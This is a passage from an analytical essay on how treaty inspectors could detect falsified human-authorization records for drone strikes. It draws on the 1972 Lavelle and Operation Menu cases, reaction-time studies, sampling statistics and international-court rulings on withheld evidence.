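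When Lavelle learned what was in the reports, he asked three of his staff officers to find a way to keep flying the missions and report them accurately. They found none, and he stopped the strikes. A form that cannot be filled in truthfully can therefore reveal a violation, but only if someone with authority compares it with what happens.

### Rosters and training records

The engagement record names the lieutenant, so inspectors can check whether she could have been at the console. They should compare the record with the duty roster, her leave and sick days, and the date she qualified to use that console. An approval in June by an operator who did not qualify until September would be hard to explain.

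Training records may also reveal a re-enactment, because it ties up a console for an evening and the staff have to log the session under some label. If the roster shows an unplanned training session a few hours after the attack, inspectors should ask to see its recording. One such session means little, since units train all the time, but a session after every disputed attack would be suspicious.

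Investigators can also check testimony against records of where people were. In January 1972 Lavelle's aircraft bombed a radar site at Moc Chau. Slay told the Senate that he had led the planning because Lavelle was in the United States. Abrams testified that Lavelle had been present and had discussed the raid with him. Clodfelter reports that recordings of Abrams's conversations confirmed this, and he therefore doubts the rest of Slay's testimony. That conclusion goes rather far, because people can honestly forget who was present eight months earlier.

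The host state also writes the rosters and can rewrite them. This takes more work if inspectors ask for two full months of rosters and compare them with payroll, gate logs and the rosters of neighboring units. A clerk who moves the lieutenant to the afternoon shift on one day also has to move whoever actually worked it.

### Separate interviews

Inspectors should ask the lieutenant about things the record leaves out, because she can learn what it says beforehand. They should also ask her colleagues related questions before any of them can compare answers.

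| Person | Question | Answer that calls for more checks |
|---|---|---|
| The lieutenant | What did you do in the ten minutes after the shot? | One that conflicts with the console's log |
| The operator beside her | Who else was in the room, and was anything broken? | One that puts someone else in her seat |
| The operator who relieved her | What did she tell you when you took over? | No mention of an attack an hour earlier |
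| The technician | When did anyone last reset this console's clock? | The evening after the attack |
| The clerk | Who receives a report after an attack, and in what form? | A second report that the state did not disclose |

Inspectors would arrive about a year after the attack, and an operator who has approved 300 attacks may not remember one truck. Honest witnesses will also disagree about small things, so a single contradiction is weak evidence of lying. Several accounts in the same words suggest that someone rehearsed the witnesses. Questions about routine are more reliable because an operator will probably remember what happens when she doesn't press the button, even if she has forgotten the attack.

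The choice of witnesses also matters, because some of the people involved may not know that the records are false. National security adviser Henry Kissinger suggested keeping the B-52 crews ignorant of their real targets, but the planners told him that the pilots and navigators would see from their instruments that they were over Cambodia. Their commander therefore briefed the pilots and navigators in person and told the rest of the crew nothing. An inspector who interviewed only the gunners would not have learned the real targets, even if the gunners answered honestly. On a drone base, the technicians and software staff are likely to be the ones who can't avoid knowing that an authorization was fabricated.

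How inspectors phrase a question can determine whether they learn anything. After the Cambodia raids became public, former defense secretary Melvin Laird said that he had approved "a separate reporting procedure" but no falsification. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said there was no intent to deceive, since key people in the chain of command knew the truth. Gabriel told the Senate he had assumed that some recipients of the ordinary report weren't entitled to the facts, and that the special message supplied those facts. All three would probably have answered no to "Did you falsify records?" But if inspectors had asked how the unit reported its strikes, at least Gabriel would have had no reason to hide the special message. The inspector general found that people talked to him freely.

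He belonged to the same air force, though, and foreign inspectors can't expect the same welcome. The treaty should at least let them speak to witnesses without an officer present. Even then, an operator deceived by the state will sincerely repeat the false account. Interviews are most useful when the operator is complicit, because her orders may exist only in people's memories.

### Protecting informants

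Franks didn't complain to the inspector at his base because the inspector was also the deputy wing commander and sometimes sat in on the sessions where staff prepared the false reports. A treaty body needs a way for informants to report without going through their own commanders.

It also has to conceal details that could identify the informant, as well as the name. Hughes's office passed on Franks's letter without his name, but in June 1972 the *New York Times* reported that the informant was a sergeant at Udorn who had written to a senator from Iowa. Franks's section had two sergeants, and the other one came from California. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that work became difficult for Franks, who asked for a transfer and ended up as a clerk typist. Slay, Gabriel and the deputy wing commander all became four-star generals, and Gabriel later led the Air Force. A soldier who knew this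 history might well decide not to report anything.

Random checks give informants some protection. If the treaty body receives a tip about the attack at 14:03, it can request that record together with 19 others chosen at random. The host state can't tell whether a tip or chance led the inspectors to the truck. The informant is less protected if the inspectors then ask about a detail that only four people knew, so they should first look for another source that could have given them that detail.

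Informants can be wrong, and some will lie. A dismissed officer may want revenge, and an enemy may pay for a false story. The state will also try to discredit honest informants, much as someone planted messages in the Moscow laboratory's database to make former staff look like extortionists. The best tips can be checked without trusting the person who sent them. For example, Franks's letter claimed that reports named the wrong targets, and the special messages proved this for four strikes.

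### Frauds that nobody reports

Operation Menu, the bombing of Cambodia, stayed officially secret for more than four years after the first raid. A newspaper reported the bombing correctly in May 1969, but the story had little effect. The false reports at Udorn went on for about six weeks before the inspector general arrived. Menu was much larger, yet its secrecy lasted longer, perhaps because fewer people at each step understood what they were seeing.

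These two cases are known because someone wrote to a senator who acted. Frauds that nobody reported left no hearings to read, so the cases can't show what share of such frauds informants expose. Both also took place in a country where a sergeant could write to a politician who opposed the war. Informants will probably write fewer letters in a host state without such politicians.

Software reduces the number of people who might report a fabrication. Every false report at Udorn needed an analyst to invent the details, and one of those analysts objected. A program that inserts commands needs only a few programmers. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in any year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. With five programmers it is about 5 percent, and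 even after ten years only about 40 percent.

The five programmers leave a history of changes to the console's software. Knight could burn his evidence, but they may not be able to destroy theirs, because their colleagues need it to keep working on the software. Inspectors should ask who requested each change to the part that records commands, and interview those people separately too.

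## Judging many records together

A program that inserts commands may need only a few programmers, but it writes hundreds of records. An inspector may find nothing wrong with any one of them, but comparing them may show that a movement repeats or that a delay never varies.

One day of fighting could produce hundreds of records to compare. Ukrainian drone units hit 875 Russian soldiers in one day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record* (2026). The number of attacks was probably also in the hundreds, though not the same, because one drone can hit several people or nobody. If an inspector needs two hours to study a record properly, 875 records would take about a year of full-time work. Inspectors would have to study a sample closely and leave the rest to software.

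### Copied movements

Suppose engineers hide an autonomous attack in June by reusing the record of a button press that the lieutenant made in March. The truck is 140 pixels to the right of her March target, so they shift the whole cursor path by 140 pixels. Comparison software can undo this shift by moving both paths to the same starting point. It then stretches them to the same length and duration and measures the average distance between them. Inspectors could watch operators pick the same target 50 times to learn how similar two genuine movements can be.

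The number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of records. An archive of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs. If one pair of genuine movements in a million looks like a copy, the software will report about one false match for every two such archives. In an archive of 10,000 records, which contains about 50 million pairs, it will report about 50. A large archive therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second measurement, such as the force on the button.

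Sampling works badly against replays, because the sample has to include two copies of the same press. Suppose a state carried out 10,000 attacks and covered 1,000 of them with replayed presses. A random sample of 100 records will contain about ten replays. If the engineers chose each replay at random from a stock of ten presses, at least two of the ten will almost certainly match. With a stock of 100 presses, the chance of a match falls to 37 percent, and with 1,000 presses to about 4 percent.

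The comparison should therefore cover the whole archive. Inspectors could run it at a base in the host state and take away only the scores, as they could when comparing control movements to identify an operator. The software would first check each file against the hash the treaty body holds, so the state couldn't substitute a cleaner file.

A match can have an innocent cause, such as a faulty recorder saving old data in place of new. But that fault would leave the old path unchanged. It wouldn't shift the path by 140 pixels so that it ended on the truck.

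### How fast people react

People need a minimum time to react. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 New Zealanders who pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 0.23 seconds, including about 0.02 seconds of equipment delay. The researchers treated any press within 0.11 seconds of the bull's-eye appearing as a false alarm.

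Choosing between two buttons takes longer. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues had almost the same group press one button for a blue P and another for letters that differed from it in color or shape. Responses took 0.55 seconds on average, and 6.5 percent were wrong.

Searching an aerial image is closer to an operator's work. Rhodes, Cowley and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, asked 417 online workers to mark every object of a given type, such as a helicopter, in satellite images. The median time to the first mark was five seconds. The workers missed about a third of the objects, and about a third of their marks were wrong.

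| Task | Typical time | Variation and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Press when anything appears | 0.23 seconds | One person's times vary by about 17 percent |
| Choose between two buttons | 0.55 seconds | One person's times vary by about 30 percent; 6.5 percent wrong |
| Mark the first object in an aerial image | 5.0 seconds (median) | 34 percent of marks wrong |
| Finish searching an aerial image | 7.9 seconds (median) | 32 percent of objects missed |

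None of these figures can serve as a legal minimum for an attack. A trained operator who has watched the same road for an hour should be faster than an online worker looking at an unfamiliar picture, especially if software has already drawn a frame around the truck. People can also react to very brief glimpses. In an experiment in *The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage*, participants saw each aerial image for 0.15 seconds and had to press a button when one contained a target.

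Noticing a truck is much easier than judging whether anyone may attack it. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* found that viewers had trouble recognizing people, or even telling their sex and age, in footage from a drone only 15 meters up. If a treaty requires the operator to tell combatants from civilians, some pictures won't show enough for her to do so, however long she looks.

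A single press after 0.09 seconds proves little, because real people sometimes press early. In the simple test, about 3 percent of responses were false alarms. If 30 approvals out of 100 came that fast, the operator wasn't responding to the pictures. Inspectors should take the time the picture appeared and the time the operator pressed from the same console, because two devices' clocks can easily differ by more than a reaction time.

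### Delays that are too regular

Software that adds approvals may wait for a believable two seconds each time. Suppose 200 approvals come 2.0 seconds after the picture on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds, or 2.5 percent of the average. People who vary as much as they did in the two-button test would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 seconds. Inspectors can see a difference that large with only 20 records, because the standard deviation measured from 20 will usually be within a third of the true one.

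Human delays also have a long tail. In Rhodes and colleagues' experiment, the mean time per picture was 16.7 seconds, more than twice the median, because a few searches took very long. A program that adds a little symmetrical noise to a two-second delay will never produce a 40-second delay like one caused by a lieutenant arguing with someone before approving.

Delays could also help inspectors identify a complicit operator. If she presses whenever a tone sounds, her presses should follow the tone by roughly a simple reaction time. The tone may not be in the record, but inspectors can measure the delay from each event the console logged and find the event for which the delays vary least. If 200 presses follow the computer's "hostile" label by 0.23 seconds, give or take 0.04, she was almost certainly reacting to the label or to something that came with it.

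A competent forger can avoid most of this. The program can take its delays from the lieutenant's own earlier approvals, so their average, spread and tail will all be right. It's harder to make each delay fit its picture. In the two-button test, people took about 0.05 seconds longer to reject a letter that shared the target's color or shape than one that shared neither. Inspectors could check whether approvals took longer when trees half hid the vehicle. The forger could make the program wait longer whenever it is less confident that it has recognized the target, though the delays might then follow that confidence more closely than any person's would.

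### Forty approvals in a minute

Suppose one console's records show 40 approvals between 16:20:00 and 16:21:00, all by the same captain and each for a different vehicle. That leaves an average of 1.5 seconds per approval, which is enough time to choose between two buttons. But if it takes five seconds to find each vehicle, finding all 40 would alone take three minutes and 20 seconds.

The captain may have seen the vehicles earlier. If the first one appeared on the screen at 16:15:00, there were six minutes for 40 targets, or nine seconds each. Inspectors should divide the time from the first vehicle's appearance to the last approval by the number of vehicles. The result is the longest average time the captain could have spent considering each vehicle, assuming one at a time. Alternatively, the captain may have made one decision about a convoy, which the software recorded 40 times. In that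 case the record should show the convoy, and the 40 vehicles should have been close together.

If none of these explanations fits, nobody judged the targets, but the state may still not have forged anything. The captain may have pressed the button 40 times, as fast as the red frames appeared. Those would be hollow approvals, but every entry would be true. Inspectors who accused the state of fabrication would then be wrong, and the state could prove it by producing the captain, the film and the button's force sensor. Inspectors can safely report that the approvals came too fast for individual judgement. Whether this breaks the treaty depends on its wording.

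Altmann proposes a related warning sign that doesn't require any records. If a swarm splits into many independent groups, it may need more operators than the state could plausibly have. Kallenborn also doubts that people could coordinate hundreds of drones at once, but he notes that drones following routes programmed in advance can look similar from outside. He would give more weight to drones that change their behavior when something unexpected happens.

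According to announcements, the number of drones per operator is rising. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). A Chinese state company claims 96, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The Pentagon said in November that it was advancing software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

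Combat use has been more modest. According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, one Ukrainian unit typically flies three drones together and others have flown up to eight, although tests have reached 25. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defense institute RUSI, describes today's swarms as mostly one operator with several platforms and says that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

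The best measurements come from an American exercise in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the workload of the people who commanded the swarm and found overload in only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates. But a commander mostly gave orders to groups, such as to survey a building, and software could choose which robots went. The enemies were printed tags that the robots' cameras could read, and the robots looked up the right response themselves. The exercise therefore didn't show that the person directing 100 robots could also judge 100 targets.

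A small swarm can raise the same problem. In a British test, eight drones picked their own targets and a human only gave the go-ahead, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026).

Inspectors would do better to count how many decisions need a person at the same time. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights on which the operator switches between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. If the final stage of an attack took two minutes of one operator's full attention, that operator could complete at most 30 attacks an hour, however many drones were in the air, and records of 90 in an hour would need an explanation.

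No fixed limit would suit every console. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots a person can supervise varies widely with the task and the interface. Their participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and had to name the color of one that vanished. Accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, but increases of two or four had no clear effect. Instead of setting one limit, the treaty body could test a state's operators on their own consoles. It would show them staged targets, including some buses, at a rising pace and record the pace at which they began to approve the buses.

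### Gaps in the sequence

A missing number in a signing device's counter has many innocent causes, so one gap means little, but inspectors can test whether 50 gaps form a pattern. Suppose the enemy jammed a unit's links for 10 percent of the year. If random faults caused the gaps, about five of the 50 should fall in those periods. If 30 do, something connects them to the jamming. The cause could be software that loses an entry when the link fails, or someone who deletes entries after drones have fired on their own. Inspectors should then choose more records from the jammed periods to examine.

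Numbering can't reveal an attack that the state never entered. To detect such omissions, inspectors need a list that someone else compiled. Suppose the state declares 900 attacks, and journalists and residents have independently documented 60. Inspectors find 54 of those 60, or 90 percent, among the declared attacks. If the 60 are typical, the state has declared about 90 percent of its attacks, and the true total is about 1,000.

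Filmed attacks may not be typical, because more people film attacks in towns than in forests. A state that mainly hides remote attacks will therefore look more honest than it is. Someone else may also have carried out some of the six missing attacks.

### Flags and false alarms

Suppose a state has fabricated 5 percent of its authorizations. An inspector's check flags 30 percent of the fabricated records and mistakenly flags 1 percent of the genuine ones. The chance that a randomly chosen record is both fabricated and flagged is 0.05 × 0.3, or 1.5 percent. If the inspector checks 100 such records, the chance of catching at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.985^100, or about 78 percent.

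That is less reassuring when the inspector has to decide what a flag means. The table compares this state with one that fabricates only 0.5 percent.

| | 5 percent fabricated | 0.5 percent fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated records in 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Fabricated records with a flag | 150 | 15 |
| Genuine records with a flag | 95 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61 percent | 13 percent |
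| Chance of a true detection in a sample of 100 | 78 percent | 14 percent |

The check is equally accurate in both columns, but the second state has far fewer fabrications, so most of its flags are false alarms. The inspector doesn't know in advance which column applies. An accusation based on one flag would be wrong about four times in ten against the first state and nearly nine times in ten against the second. Even a completely honest state would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one flag in a sample of 100 records.

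A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry into that record. The treaty body can also set a threshold for the number of flags that an honest state would hardly ever reach. In a sample of 100 records, an honest state gets five or more flags only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the state that fabricates 5 percent of its records reaches five flags only about one time in ten, so this threshold would usually miss it.

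A larger sample solves much of this problem. With 1,000 records, the limit could be 20 flags. An honest state would still reach it only about 0.3 percent of the time, while the state that fabricates 5 percent would reach it about 85 percent of the time. But at two hours a record, the review would take one inspector more than a year.

Inspectors can also look where cheating is most likely. If 20 percent of a state's records from jammed periods are fabricated, 88 percent of the records flagged there will actually be fabricated. Inspectors should still choose part of the sample at random from all records. Otherwise they can't estimate how common fabrication is overall, and the state will learn which records inspectors never check.

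Even if a check flags none of 100 records, up to 10 percent of the state's records could still be false, at 95 percent confidence, if the check catches only 30 percent of fabrications.

### When checks add up

Three different checks that each catch 30 percent of fabrications should catch more together. If they fail independently, a fabrication gets past all three with a probability of 0.7^3, or about 34 percent, so together they catch about 66 percent.

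Checks that read the same device don't fail independently. Suppose one check looks at reaction times and another at cursor movements, both using the console's log. In half of all fabrications, the state has altered the console so well that neither check finds anything. In the other half, each catches 60 percent. Each check alone then catches 30 percent of all fabrications, and together they catch 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^2), or 42 percent. Two independent checks with the same individual rates would catch 51 percent. Ten more checks of the same log could not raise the total above 50 percent.

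The figure of 78 percent has the same weakness. It assumes that the check has an independent 30 percent chance of catching each fabricated record. If a single program wrote all of them, the check may catch either every one or none. If the chance of catching them all is 30 percent, the chance of detecting anything in 100 records is just under 30 percent, and even 10,000 records wouldn't raise it above 30 percent. Against an inserted command, a different kind of evidence is more useful than a larger sample.

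False alarms can also share a cause. A console with a bad clock may raise twelve flags, but they are evidence of only one fault. Before inspectors count flags against a limit, they should group those that a single fault could explain.

Checks provide stronger evidence together when different parties control the evidence. An intercept from a neighboring country and the order of events in the drone's sealed glass box have little in common, so the state would have to defeat each separately. A matching hash and a valid signature both depend on what the console's software fed into them. When checks all come from one device, agreement between them adds little, but a conflict is still informative. For example, if a program wrote both the log and the film, and the film shows the finger going down a tenth of a second after the time recorded in the log, the program has made a mistake.

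An independent second check is especially useful on records that already have a flag. In the state that fabricates 0.5 percent, the first check of 10,000 records produces 15 true flags and about 100 false ones. A second check with the same error rates would flag four or five of the 15 but only about one of the 100. Roughly 82 percent of the records with two flags would be fabricated, up from 13 percent after the first check. But the second check would miss ten or eleven of the 15 fabrications, so passing it doesn't clear a record.

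### A scale of findings

"Compliant" and "violation" would force inspectors to say more than they know. They could use four findings for each record.

| Finding | Evidence it needs | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The record passes every check, and no outside evidence conflicts with it | A fabrication that the checks can't detect; a hollow approval |
| Unexplained | A failed check, a gap or an implausible time that the state hasn't accounted for | A fault, poor maintenance or a lost file |
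| Contradicted by independent evidence | A particular entry conflicts with evidence that the host state couldn't alter | An honest mistake in the record |
| Shown to be fabricated | Someone made the false entry deliberately, and no fault or mistake explains it after the state has answered | A real authorization that staff restaged because the original recording failed |

Inspectors would report hollow approvals separately, because an approval given after 0.3 seconds can still be genuine. Ranking a genuine approval between "unexplained" and "fabricated" would wrongly suggest forgery.

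The record of the shot at 14:03:07.4 could pass through all four. When the file arrives, its hash matches and the lieutenant's signature is valid. The drone sent its picture at 14:03:02.0 and she pressed at 14:03:05.1, so she had at most 3.1 seconds to look at the truck. That is short but believable for someone already watching the road, so the finding is "consistent".

Then the enemy hands over the captured drone, and its glass box contains no identifier from the console. Jamming could account for that, so the finding changes to "unexplained". The inspectors ask which link carried the command. The state names a radio channel and says no other link was available.

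Three receivers outside the state's control recorded that channel, and all three show silence from 14:02:40 to 14:03:30. The inspectors have checked that the receivers were working and had regularly picked up this link before. A clock error of a few seconds can't explain 50 seconds of silence. The command in the record didn't travel over that channel, so the entry is now "contradicted by independent evidence". But a clerk with no intent to deceive may have invented the approval time because the form wouldn't save without one.

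Finally, the comparison at the base shows that the lieutenant's cursor movement is a copy of one from March, shifted by 140 pixels. The treaty body has held the hash of the March record since spring, so the March movement is the original. No clerk or faulty recorder would have moved the copied path onto the truck. If the state has no better explanation, the inspectors can report that the approval was "shown to be fabricated".

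They should state separately what they know about who chose the target. The truck came into view only during the silence, so nobody at the console could have seen it and then approved the attack. If the state now claims that someone approved the attack earlier, it has to explain why it forged an approval when it already had a real one.

### When the state withholds a record

The host state may answer a request for a record by saying that a disk failed or that the file is too secret. If failing to produce a record has no consequences, the audit stops working. A state with five fabricated records in a sample of 100 could withhold exactly those five, and the inspectors would find the other 95 in order.

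International courts have been cautious about drawing conclusions from similar refusals. Under its statute, the International Court of Justice can ask a government for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, but the statute has no rule on what follows. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court asked Britain for naval orders about the passage of its warships through Albanian waters. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the court declined to conclude anything from the refusal beyond what the events showed.

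In the same case, mines had damaged two British ships in the channel, and Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil. The court held that a state in this position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, so the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A treaty body is in much the same position as Britain when a state controls the console, the drone and the staff.

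In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, Serbia supplied minutes of a defense council with passages blacked out. The court refused Bosnia's request to demand the full minutes, because Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. Bosnia suggested that the court could draw its own conclusions, and the court wrote in its 2007 judgment only that it had noted the suggestion. It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but hadn't committed it. The court's vice-president dissented, partly because he thought the court should have asked for the full minutes.

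The European Court of Human Rights has gone further in a series of cases about people who disappeared in Chechnya, in which Russia refused to hand over investigation files. Where relatives and witnesses had made a plausible case that Russian servicemen had taken someone away, the court required Russia to explain why the files couldn't help or to give a convincing account of what had happened. When Russia did neither, the court drew inferences against it.

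For engagement records, this suggests that a refusal should count as "unexplained" and never, by itself, as proof of fabrication, though it can make other evidence more persuasive. If the three receivers picked up no transmission and the state then withholds the drone's log, which could have shown that the command arrived by another route, inspectors may reasonably conclude that the log wouldn't have helped the state. If there is no outside evidence, they can say only that the state didn't produce the record.

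Secrecy alone shouldn't excuse a refusal. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 1997 that states couldn't withhold evidence by invoking national security, but it allowed special arrangements, such as a single judge examining the documents in private. Two inspectors could likewise view a record at a base in the host state and leave without a copy.

Some records will genuinely be lost in a war. The treaty should require a state to report each lost record when it discovers the loss, before anyone knows which attacks the inspectors will choose. Inspectors can then compare the share of records reported lost with the share missing from their sample. If the state reported 2 percent of its records as lost during the year but can't find 10 percent of those in the sample, chance is an unlikely explanation. If an honest state loses 2 percent of its records at random, fewer than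 one in 10,000 samples of 100 records would have ten or more missing.
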